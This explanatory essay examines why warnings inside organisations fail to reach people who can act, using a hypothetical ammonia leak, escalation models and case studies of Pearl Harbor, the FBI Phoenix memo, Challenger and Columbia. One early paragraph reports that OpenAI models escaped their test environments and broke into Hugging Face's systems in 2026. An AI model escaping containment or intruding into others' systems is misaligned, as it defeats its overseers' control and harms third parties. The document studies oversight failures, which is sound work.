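# Warning signals inside organisations: why they fail to reach the people who must act, and how escalation is designed

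## What a warning must pass through before anyone acts

Organisations that do dangerous or complicated work rely on their staff to notice when something is going wrong. A nurse might see infections rising on a ward, or an engineer might see an odd reading from a pump. These observations are *warning signals* because they may indicate danger and someone could pass them on. After a disaster, investigators often find that someone inside the organisation had noticed a warning signal in good time, but that the people who could have acted on it never heard, heard too late, or heard and did nothing.

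*Early warnings, weak signals and learning from healthcare disasters* (Macrae, 2014) describes this pattern in medicine. Inquiries into disasters such as the one at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, often find many early signs that the responsible people had "missed, misunderstood or discounted". *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports a recent case in artificial intelligence. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments before the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026.

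Macrae's three verbs describe quite different failures. Better instruments might have helped if nobody saw the sign, but they would not have helped if somebody saw it, understood it and set it aside. This section therefore follows the path of a warning one step at a time.

### Seven steps

Writers on intelligence have described warning as a series of steps for decades. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a study of warning in the US intelligence services, cites a CIA account of a "fragile chain of warning" in which a break at any step can lead to failure. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* similarly notes that in the US government, people in many different roles view a piece of information before it reaches a policymaker with the authority to decide, and any of them may misjudge it. For an ordinary organisation, seven steps are enough. Someone must notice the sign, interpret it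 as possible danger and report it. Someone else must relay it. A person with authority must receive it and decide what to do, and then somebody must act.

A hypothetical cold-storage warehouse uses ammonia, a poisonous gas, for refrigeration. On a Friday night, a technician walks past a compressor and smells a trace of ammonia. A seal may be failing, or the smell may be left over from the afternoon, when a crew drained oil from the machine and let a little gas out.

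The warning can end there if the technician has a cold, or has worked beside the compressor for so long that a faint smell no longer registers. A technician who does smell it must then interpret it, and may remember the oil, decide that the smell is harmless and walk on. That conclusion is sensible and will usually be correct, which is why cases like this are hard. The technician is a *single ambiguous source*, meaning one person, team or instrument whose observation also has a harmless explanation. Harvard Medical School's *Ambiguous Threats*, an account of a workshop on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, calls the danger itself an ambiguous threat, "something that might or might not cause serious harm". The workshop's example was the foam that struck the shuttle seconds into its launch, which could have been a danger to the mission or a routine maintenance matter.

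Even if the technician is uneasy, they may be afraid to report it, because the last person who phoned the maintenance manager at night over a false alarm was criticised for weeks. IIM Bangalore's *Unnoticed Problems and Overlooked Opportunities* describes research suggesting that employees may also overlook problems, or fail to mention them, when they trust their managers, because they assume that a capable manager can handle whatever comes up. A formal reporting system does not guarantee that people will raise their concerns. *Making soft intelligence hard*, an interview study at three health care sites, suggests that some concerns stay in "a hidden world of confidences and half-secrets" and never reach managers.

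Say the technician tells the shift supervisor. The supervisor is a *relay*, a person or team that receives a warning and decides whether to pass it on. The *escalation path* is the set route by which a warning moves to people with more authority. In the warehouse, it runs from technician to supervisor to maintenance manager to site director. The supervisor may decide that the smell is not worth passing on, or may weaken the warning by writing "slight odour, compressor 3, probably oil" in a shift log with forty other entries. Some organisations have no set path. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how evaluators of an AI developer might raise concerns, warns that without a formal process there is little assurance that significant findings will reach senior decision makers. It considers making a named senior employee accountable for the response better than having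 no process, but notes that the evaluators would still have little recourse if that person responded badly.

The log goes to the maintenance manager's inbox on Friday night, and the supervisor thinks of the warning as delivered, but the manager doesn't open it until Monday. Even a warning that someone reads may not convince them. Proctor repeats a retort that Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser, reputedly made to intelligence officers: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me."

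The technician could also skip the path and post a message in the company's chat. *Internal broadcast* is one employee's ability to send a message to most of the staff with almost no effort, usually by workplace chat. Hundreds of people might read about the compressor that way, but quite possibly none of them has the authority to switch it off. Both routes can use the same tool. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab whose documented incident process uses an internal chat platform as its reporting channel. Staff there assess each incident and decide how intensively to investigate it, whereas a general chat channel may have nobody assigned to do this.

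Suppose the manager does read the log on Friday night, but believes that only the site director may stop a compressor cooling a warehouse full of food. The director, who got a copy, assumes that the manager is dealing with it, so neither of them decides what to do. They lack clear *decision rights*, the rules for who may stop, continue or restart an activity. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists clear authority for disruptive steps, such as isolating a machine or pausing a model's training, among the conditions for responding effectively to AI incidents. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised to clarify who decides on a pause and who approves a restart.

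A *tripwire* goes further by obliging a named person to take a named action when a condition fixed in advance is met. For instance, if two people smell ammonia within an hour, the shift supervisor must shut the compressor down. A tired supervisor then doesn't have to make a judgement at two in the morning, but somebody has to work out the condition and the action beforehand. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues that workable triggers require agreed categories of harm and measurable scales of severity. In the warehouse, that might mean buying a gas meter and agreeing which reading triggers the shutdown.

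A warning can still fail after someone decides to act on it. At the warehouse, the director orders the compressor off, but nobody on the night shift knows which valve isolates it. The response can also be too weak. *Assessing policy readiness for climate-informed infectious disease early warning systems in Vietnam* quotes a health official who said that one form of disease surveillance can pick up signs one or two days earlier, "but most of the time we do not act strongly on that". The study emphasises that early information does little good where nobody has defined responsibilities, thresholds for response and procedures, and the warehouse has the same gaps.

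### Misses and false alarms

Everyone along the path can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a failure to act on a real danger, and a *false alarm* is action taken when there was none. If the supervisor phones the manager at every whiff of ammonia, few leaks will be missed, but the warehouse will often stop unnecessarily. Phoning only when the smell is strong makes stoppages rare, but leaves some leaks unattended until they are bad. A failing seal and a little spilled gas can smell the same, so as long as the supervisor has only the smell to go on, changing how strong it must be before phoning reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

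Intelligence writers disagree about whether a false alarm or a missed warning is worse. Proctor cites one view that people forgive a false alarm much more easily than a failure to warn of something that then happens. Others hold that either error can do damage, and that repeated false alarms make people less responsive. False alarms can also harm the person who raises them. Ethos' *Looking for Trouble* (2010), an essay on how governments detect crises, recommends that leaders keep subordinates who speculate freely about threats, but acknowledges that such people will often be wrong and that credibility is hard to regain. A false alarm on Friday therefore does harm beyond that day's stoppage if it makes the manager slower to pick up the phone the next time.

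Waiting for better evidence sometimes works, but Proctor describes a model from the US Defense Warning Network in which the opportunity for preventive decisions shrinks as a threat becomes more likely and less ambiguous. Better evidence would help if it came early, but by the time the seal is plainly failing, there may be no time left to clear the building.

### What one doubtful report is worth

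Suppose that danger is present in 1% of cases, and that a report appears in 70% of the dangerous cases and, by mistake, in 10% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but many organisations face similar ones.

Out of 10,000 cases, then, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are harmless. The dangerous cases produce 70 reports and the harmless ones produce 990. Someone who receives a report is looking at one of 1,060, of which 70 are real:

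P(danger, given one report) = (0.01 × 0.70) / (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.007 / 0.106 ≈ 6.6%

A supervisor who says "it's probably nothing" is right, since more than nine in ten such reports are false, but so is a technician who says the danger is far more likely than it was an hour ago, since its probability has risen more than sixfold to 6.6%. They can agree on these facts and still argue about what to do. Whether 6.6% is enough to stop work depends on the consequences of a stoppage and of an accident.

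A second report raises the probability of danger much further, provided that it is independent of the first. Before any report, the odds of danger are 1 to 99. A report is seven times as likely in a dangerous case as in a harmless one (70% against 10%), so each independent report multiplies the odds by seven. One report makes the odds 7 to 99, which is the 6.6% probability above. Two make them 49 to 99, or about 33%, and three would make them 343 to 99, or about 78%.

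Two reports are independent if one does not make the other more likely among the dangerous cases, and the same holds among the harmless cases. Reports from two technicians who smell the same leftover fumes are not independent, because whatever misled one will probably mislead the other. A pressure gauge that shows a slow loss of gas is much closer to being independent of a technician's report, because leftover fumes would not affect it. Reports can also be partly independent. If a second report follows the first in 85% of dangerous cases and 50% of harmless ones, it multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.7 and raises the probability from 6.6% to about 11%.

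Repeating a warning does not make it more likely to be true. If the site director hears about the smell from the supervisor and then from the manager, and both heard about it from the technician, the probability of a leak is still 6.6%, because the second account would have arrived whether or not there was a leak. People far from the source can easily mistake repetition for confirmation. Before the Iraq war, forged documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger persuaded officials partly because the story seemed to come from several places. A US intelligence official later told the *Los Angeles Times* that it was "the same bad information coming in different doors".

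The opposite mistake, failing to combine independent reports, is just as possible. Two technicians at opposite ends of the warehouse might each make an independent observation and tell a different supervisor. Each supervisor, with only one report, puts the chance of danger at 6.6% and does not act, but someone with both reports would put it at 33%.

The same figures show how reducing one error increases the other, and how better evidence affects this trade-off. The table compares four rules for when to act, assuming independent observers who are each as reliable as the one above.

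| Rule for acting | Misses among 100 dangerous cases | False alarms among 9,900 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| The only observer reports | 30 | 990 |
| At least one of two observers reports | 9 | 1,881 |
| Both of two observers report | 51 | 99 |
| At least two of three observers report | 22 | 277 |

Compared with relying on one observer, an organisation that has two and acts on either report catches nearly every real danger but almost doubles its false alarms. If it waits for both reports, false alarms fall by nine tenths, but it misses half the real dangers. Of these rules, only acting when two of three observers report a danger improves on the single observer in both respects, because the third observer adds new information. That gain would shrink, and could vanish, if all three observers were reading the same faulty gauge.

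### Four explanations and three disputes

There are four main explanations for why warnings fail, and several can be true of the same case. The warning may get lost among other signals or between offices. The people who hear it may explain it away. Those who noticed the danger may say nothing because they fear the consequences of speaking up. Or the warning may arrive intact, but the person who receives it has no obligation to act.

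The explanations call for different remedies. People who study or run such organisations disagree on three questions that affect which remedy to choose: whether organisations mostly lose warnings or receive them and refuse to act, whether a single doubtful report should be enough to stop work, and whether it helps to tell the whole staff.

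## First explanation: the warning is lost among other signals and between offices

A warning can fail even when everyone who handles it does a reasonable job. People in a large organisation receive far more reports than they can study, most of those reports turn out to be false or irrelevant, and several offices may each hold only one piece of an important warning. If warnings usually fail this way, blaming individuals after a disaster will do little to prevent the next one.

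The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made the classic case for this explanation in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Japan's attack on the US fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941 surprised the American government, even though it was reading top-secret Japanese codes. Wohlstetter argued that officials had many true signals, but that a mass of incomplete and conflicting reports, which she called "noise", hid them. According to *Roberta Wohlstetter*, a History News Network article about the book, other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines as the target, and earlier alarms that came to nothing had lowered America's guard. The true signals were also scattered among agencies. Bureaucracy slowed some of them down, and security rules kept others from people who could have used them.

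Noise can be a problem even when every report is accurate. Suppose analysts intercept a message showing that Japan is preparing for war, and that they would be equally likely to see it whether the target were Hawaii or the Philippines. The message makes war more likely without making Hawaii the likelier target, and a hundred similar messages would not change that. Once the attack has happened, all hundred look like warnings about Pearl Harbor. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," Wohlstetter wrote. The 9/11 Commission quoted this passage in *Foresight—and Hindsight* when it judged the officials who had failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001.

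### A large contact on the radar

The radar station at Opana, on the north coast of Oahu, Hawaii, had been operating for only two weeks on the morning of the Japanese attack. According to Hawaii Aviation's *December 7, 1941*, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott had started work at 4 a.m. and were due to finish at 7. The National Park Service's *Opana Radar Site* records that they were still practising with the equipment at 7:02, when they detected approaching aircraft.

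Elliott later testified that he suggested calling the information centre at Fort Shafter, and after some debate Lockard did so. Most of the centre's staff had gone to breakfast. The only officer present was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot who, according to the aviation historian Barrett Tillman (2021), had seen the centre only once before and had nobody to consult. Lockard told him that the flight was the largest he had ever seen on the equipment. Tyler suspected it was a group of American B-17 bombers coming from the mainland. Monmouth Timeline, a local history project, adds that he also thought of bombers from a nearby airfield and of Navy patrol planes. At about 7:20 he replied, "Don't worry about it."

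The two privates went on plotting the aircraft until they lost contact at 7:40. The first bombs fell at 7:55. The aircraft were the first wave of the attack, 183 planes, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

Every step before Tyler had worked, with the operators noticing the contact, thinking it unusual and reporting it in under twenty minutes. Tyler's guess was also reasonable, because B-17s were due from San Francisco that morning and would have appeared on the radar as a large contact. The contact's exceptional size was probably the best clue that these were not the B-17s. Lockard could see that the size was exceptional, but Tyler had no training on the radar, so he had little idea how large a contact the bombers would make. An experienced colleague in the room might have known what to ask.

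Someone had left a trainee in charge over breakfast. The Star-Advertiser attributes Tyler's reply partly to American military complacency on Oahu. This is a fair objection to the claim that nobody was at fault, but it places the fault with the people who ran the warning service rather than with Tyler. It is also unclear how much a better answer would have achieved, since only 35 minutes remained before the attack.

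### The Phoenix memo

Sixty years later, a warning inside the FBI, the US federal police and domestic intelligence agency, failed over two months to reach the people who needed it. Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, Arizona, had noticed that an unusual number of people under investigation were studying aviation, as pilots or engineers. In a memo dated 10 July 2001, he suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation colleges so they could one day attack civil aviation. He asked headquarters to consider contacting such colleges, discussing his theory with other intelligence agencies and seeking access to visa records. Williams knew of no specific plot, so he marked the memo "routine", and he expected a review to take at least a couple of months.

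The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General traced the memo's path through the FBI in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005). The Phoenix office did not upload the memo to the computer system until 27 July. The system notified only the person assigned to deal with the memo, not the people to whom Williams had addressed it. On 30 July an assistant assigned it to an analyst whom the inspector general calls Ellen.

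Ellen thought the memo belonged to the unit that dealt with bin Laden. An analyst there, "Jane", was busy and asked for a week. On 7 August they agreed that Jane would take it over, and Ellen closed the task in the computer system, because her unit chief wanted staff to close tasks promptly. Jane emailed the memo to an analyst in a field office that had once investigated one of the men. That analyst read it and did not reply. Jane also described the memo briefly to her acting unit chief, who agreed she should do some research first but never saw the memo itself. More urgent threats then took up her time, and she had not returned to it by 11 September.

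Williams had also sent the memo to New York, where agents ran many of the bin Laden investigations. It arrived with a label meaning that nobody had to do anything except read it. One agent on the bin Laden squad read it, thought the theory had no basis in fact, and did not reply.

The 9/11 Commission found in *The System Was Blinking Red* that no manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks. One of the unit chiefs named on it told the inspector general that he reviewed 30 to 45 such documents a day and relied on seven analysts to pick out what mattered. The inspector general concluded that nobody had broken the FBI's rules, and criticised several people for errors of judgement but put much more blame on the FBI's system for handling intelligence.

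The memo might have been more useful alongside other reports, but nobody put them together. In 1998 an FBI pilot in Oklahoma had noticed large numbers of Middle Eastern men learning to fly. In August 2001 the authorities in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Williams had been more worried about bombs on aircraft than about suicide pilots, and the Commission did not believe that prompt action on his memo would have uncovered the plot. But it thought the memo might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously a month later.

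### Relays in series and in parallel

A simple model shows how much an organisation's structure can matter even if its people stay the same. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They called an organisation a hierarchy if a project must win approval at every level, and a polyarchy if any one of several people can approve it. The same reasoning applies to warnings, if "approving" a warning means passing it on.

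Say that each relay passes on 80% of true warnings and 30% of false ones, and that relays make their mistakes independently. Three relays in series, like a supervisor, a manager and a director's deputy, must all pass a warning before the director hears it:

True warnings: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or 51%

False warnings: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 3%

Three relays in parallel can each take a warning straight to the director, so a warning fails to arrive only if all three stop it:

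True warnings: 1 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.992, or 99%

False warnings: 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.657, or 66%

The parallel routes lose almost none of the true warnings, while the other arrangement loses half, even though the people are equally good in both. But the parallel routes also let through a great many false warnings, which is a serious drawback when real danger is rare. In the earlier example, 10,000 cases produced 1,060 reports, 70 true and 990 false. The table shows what would happen to those reports under five arrangements.

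| Arrangement | True warnings that arrive, of 70 | False warnings that arrive, of 990 | Share of arriving warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relay | 56 | 297 | 16% |
| Three relays in series | 36 | 27 | 57% |
| Three parallel routes, any of which suffices | 69 | 650 | 10% |
| Three relays in series, plus a separate route with one relay | 63 | 316 | 17% |
| Three readers, at least two of whom must agree | 63 | 214 | 23% |

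A director at the top of three layers receives only 63 warnings, and more than half of them are true, so the system seems to the director to work very well. The director cannot see the 34 true warnings that stopped lower down. This may be one reason organisations keep so many layers.

If one of the three layers were removed, the director would receive about nine more true warnings and about 62 more false ones. This is worthwhile if missing a real danger does more than about seven times as much harm as dealing with a false warning. That is surely true of a chemical leak or a terrorist attack, but it may not be true of a late delivery.

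Long chains can lose many warnings even when each relay is reliable. An article from the Hoover Institution describes how US intelligence estimates in 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, went down "an assembly line of eight or more stations" before release. If each of eight relays passed on 90% of true warnings, only 43% would get through. This calculation fits the estimates only loosely, because a committee reviewing an estimate is more likely to soften a warning than to stop it, but a warning softened a little by each of eight committees may still not alarm anybody.

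The fourth row of the table includes a *bypass route*, a permitted way to carry a warning past one's own manager or team. In the warehouse, the technician might have the right to phone the site's safety officer, who can go straight to the director. With this route added to the three layers, 63 true warnings arrive instead of 36. But the safety officer has to judge the warning independently. The technician gains very little if the officer checks every call with the maintenance manager and drops the matter when the manager dismisses it. A company-wide chat channel is also a parallel route, with hundreds of people who could pass a warning on.

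The last row shows a small committee, in which three people read every warning and it goes to the director if two of them find it credible. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added this arrangement in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, where they also considered the cost of evaluating each project more often. Like the earlier rule of acting when two of three observers report, the committee beats a single relay on both counts, but it takes three times as much reading, and the FBI's analysts in 2001 could hardly keep up with reading each report once. The committee members do 3,180 readings between them, whereas three relays in series do only about 1,550, because each relay sees only what the one below has passed on.

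### When relays share a blind spot

All these figures depend on relays making different mistakes. Suppose instead that three relays have had the same training and think alike, so that they all stop the same 20% of true warnings and are all fooled by the same false ones. Together they pass on 80% of true warnings and 30% of false ones, whether they are in series or in parallel. A single relay would do the same, so adding layers or routes makes no difference.

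Most organisations probably fall between these extremes. If 15% of true warnings look harmless to everyone with a certain background, at most 85% can get through, however many parallel routes run through people with that background.

The readers of the Phoenix memo seem to have had a blind spot of this kind. Jane, the field-office analyst and the New York agent all worked in different offices, and all three told the inspector general it was well known that Middle Eastern or Arab students trained in American aviation schools. This was true, and it made the pattern that worried Williams look ordinary. They also had other doubts, some specific to bin Laden's organisation, but a fourth reader with the same experience would probably have reacted similarly. American planners in 1941 shared the assumption that Japan was unlikely to start a war it could not hope to win. Investigators of the Challenger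 and Columbia space shuttle losses found that engineers and managers had together grown used to faults that should have alarmed them.

A bypass route is therefore most useful if it leads to someone who knows different things from the manager. A more senior person from the same department may have more authority, but is likely to see nothing unusual in the same warnings.

### The warnings that proved false

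Inquiries into disasters have a weakness as evidence for this explanation. Investigators work backwards from the disaster, so they know what kind of warning to look for among thousands of reports, and they will nearly always find one.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He later wrote in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book had strongly influenced the research. Participants read a short description of a real but unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the event ended. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred, so most of them had false information.

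People who read that the British had won put the probability of a British victory at 57% on average, compared with 34% among people who did not know the ending. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the probability people gave to a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and in every one people rated the reported outcome as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also affected which facts seemed important. Participants rated the relevance of the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 out of 7 if they thought the British had won, but at 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. This is close to what Wohlstetter described, because people recognised a fact as a signal once they knew the outcome.

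In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they overestimated what they would have known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat his work, with 890 participants, and two failures. The effect may therefore be less dependable than it appeared from the original 24 out of 24.

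Even an investigator with no hindsight bias would have a misleading sample. Someone who studied only the 100 dangerous cases in the earlier example would find a report in 70 of them and conclude that reports are an excellent sign of danger and that managers who ignore them are reckless. They would never see the 990 false reports, because nothing happened afterwards to investigate.

Anyone who thinks the FBI should have acted on the Phoenix memo needs a rule that would have picked it out, and some idea of how many other memos that rule would also have picked out. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, probably hundreds of thousands. On 24 May 2001 alone, officials were dealing with reports of plots in Yemen and Italy and of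 a cell in Canada.

Inquiries overlook successes too. In the summer of 2001, foreign governments detained several terrorist operatives in a campaign that followed the surge of warnings. The Commission thought the detentions had perhaps averted attacks on two or three US embassies. Inquiries also miss cases in which a true warning got lost but the organisation was lucky, so studying disasters alone could make a warning system look either worse or better than it is.

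These objections weaken claims about blame much more than claims about structure. It is hard to know what a sensible analyst should have made of the Phoenix memo in August 2001, but the FBI's computer system failed to alert addressees to any memo, whether or not a disaster followed. An organisation could look for faults like this before an accident by taking a random sample of last year's warnings, including those that proved false, and tracing how far each one travelled, how long it took and who stopped it. That would also replace the invented 80% and 30% with real figures.

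### Shorter paths and a place to join reports

If warnings mostly get lost, the remedy is to shorten the escalation path, open parallel routes and give somebody the job of combining reports. To shorten the path, an organisation has to ask what each relay adds. Ellen could see at once that the Phoenix memo belonged elsewhere, so she added very little to it, but passing it through her took a week and ended with the task marked as closed. Sending it directly to the bin Laden unit would have avoided both problems, although Jane would have been just as busy.

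After the attacks, the FBI's head of international terrorism operations ordered that such tasks go to supervisors and not only to analysts. This helps if the supervisor and the analyst receive a memo at the same time, which gives it a second route, but it adds a layer if the analyst sees the memo only after the supervisor has approved it.

The 9/11 Commission (2004) recommended a National Counterterrorism Center to bring together foreign and domestic intelligence, and a network through which agencies could share information. Combining reports can be very valuable, as the example of the two warehouse supervisors who each held one report shows, provided that whoever combines them records where each one came from. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a mathematical study that returns to Pearl Harbor, accordingly makes an analyst's choice between raising the alarm and waiting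 depend on whether the signals are independent or correlated, and on how fast the crisis is developing.

A joining office also needs people with time to read. The FBI had a division whose research specialists were supposed to look for patterns across cases, but by mid-2000 only ten of them worked on counterterrorism. The only one assigned to bin Laden moved to another unit in early July 2001, as Williams was writing his memo, and nobody replaced her. Jane told the inspector general that she kept the memo partly because she did not believe the division had anyone to work on it. Parallel routes would make this shortage worse, because the bypass route in the table brings in more than ten false warnings for every extra true one.

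## Second explanation: the organisation explains the warning away

The second explanation starts from cases in which a warning reached people with the time and knowledge to judge it. They discussed it, sometimes for years, and decided that it described an ordinary part of their work. Adding more routes and readers does little to help if every reader reaches that conclusion.

The British sociologist Barry Turner was among the first to study this. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he examined public inquiries into three disasters and found that in all of them institutions held rigid beliefs and neglected complaints from outsiders, while "decoy" problems drew attention away from the real one. One of the disasters was at Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people. By Turner's account, residents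 who worried about the heaps thought the danger came from very fine waste, so they believed the problem was solved when the National Coal Board agreed to stop tipping it.

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner described an *incubation period* before a disaster, in which people overlook or misunderstand a growing number of events that contradict their organisation's beliefs about danger. This period ends with an event that nobody can explain away. A long incubation period leaves plenty of time to intervene, but people usually recognise it only afterwards, and many harmless oddities also last for years.

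### How damaged seals became normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber seals called O-rings in the joints to hold in the hot gas, and one joint leaked. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but NASA had kept flying the shuttle.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch as a case of misconduct, but changed her mind after reading NASA's records. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to accept departures from their own original standard. Vaughan explains in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that engineers first treated O-ring damage as a sign of possible danger, then analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The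 shuttle then flew safely, and the decision became a precedent for accepting the same damage, or slightly more, the next time.

Vaughan distinguished three kinds of signal that made it easier to explain warnings away. *Mixed signals* occurred when damage on one flight was followed by a repair and several flights without damage, which suggested the repair had worked. *Weak signals* came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. *Routine signals* came so often that people stopped finding them alarming.

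She also asked why nobody higher up intervened. Her answer was *structural secrecy*, meaning that an organisation's structure, and people's dependence on others for information, can hide how serious a problem is from those who oversee the work, even when nobody is concealing anything. At the lowest level of NASA's review before each flight, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the material had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes, and the doubts were no longer mentioned.

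The shuttle's safe returns were also weaker evidence than they seemed. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998) reports that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If Feynman was right, 24 flights in a row would still be safe 79% of the time (0.99²⁴), so the record was almost no help in choosing between the two estimates, even though they differed by a factor of 1,000.

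### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the space shuttle Challenger's launch in Florida the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). This alarmed engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's boosters. At 8:45 that evening they began a teleconference with NASA managers in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which ran the booster project. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, later took testimony from many of those involved.

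Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold rubber would harden and take longer to seal the joint, as if a brick were being pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. His main evidence was the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, when the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had blown past seals in both boosters and left jet-black grease over wide arcs of the joints. But gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how cold rubber springs back.

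Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He asked whether NASA would have to wait until April.

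Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private, and the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued with their managers until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and at about 11 p.m. the company rejoined the call and recommended launching, saying that temperature was a concern but the data were inconclusive. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

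The data supported the engineers' warning more strongly than they appeared to. The commission later pointed out that the discussion had compared only flights with damage. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. Seven had damage to the O-rings in these joints, including all four of the coldest. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. The engineers had raised temperature as the danger before the accident, so this was not a pattern found by searching the data afterwards. Even so, they could not use it to predict what would happen at 26°F, a temperature at which no shuttle had flown.

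Normally a contractor had to convince NASA that its equipment was ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out at the hearing that this had been impossible. Five of the seals held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Thiokol's engineers could show that the launch would take the seals outside all their flight experience, which was a good reason to wait but did not prove that they would fail.

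The people with the final say knew nothing of this argument. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, had advised telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, but Lovingood's superior Stanley Reinartz decided not to. Around midnight Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would collect the boosters from the sea, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the matter resolved at his level. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, and Gene Thomas, the launch director, did not know of the argument either. None of the three knew that Mulloy had waived a formal launch constraint concerning the O-rings six times in a row. Thomas testified that with this information, NASA would not have launched below 53°F.

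### A mistake or a choice?

The Rogers Commission concluded that the decision to launch Challenger was flawed and that managers at Marshall tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them to their superiors. It found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

Vaughan disputed much of the evidence for wrongdoing. The commission had treated the waivers as evasions of a safety rule, but she found that NASA's rules allowed them after an extra review. Feynman had been shocked to find the words "acceptable risk" in the booster documents, but NASA used them for every part of the shuttle. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference, but the commission heard testimony only from the seven who opposed the launch. Vaughan concluded that the people involved had followed the rules and made a terrible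 mistake.

The philosopher Robert Allinson thought this explanation excused the managers. He argued that anyone who wants to risk lives must justify doing so, so the managers had no right to demand proof of danger. He also thought they should have told Aldrich even if the rules did not require it. Allinson rejected Vaughan's claim that the group's culture made a different decision unlikely. Boisjoly objected to it too, telling Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets."

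Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the last night. The engineers who opposed the launch had helped write the assessments that made O-ring damage acceptable, so it is hard to blame the whole history on reckless managers. But Lovingood worked in the same office as Reinartz, under the same rules, and thought Aldrich should know. So a telephone call was well within what that culture allowed, and if Thomas's testimony is right, it would have stopped the launch. Allinson overstates how united the engineers were. Vaughan found that some favoured launching, although Boisjoly testified that none of them had said so in the room.

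### Columbia and the missing photographs

NASA redesigned the joints and flew the shuttle again in 1988. On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam about two feet long broke away from its fuel tank. It struck the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, according to NASA (2011). Sixteen days later, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

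Foam loss had come to seem normal, much as O-ring damage had. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* recounts that engineers regarded foam loss as dangerous early in the programme, because even a thumbnail could mark parts of the shuttle's heat protection. *History As Cause* (2003) notes that foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10% of the flights for which the board had visible evidence. The shuttle had come home each time, and managers came to see foam loss as a maintenance problem.

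Engineers who saw the launch film wanted a military satellite or telescope to photograph the wing in orbit. In text reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the board counted three separate requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

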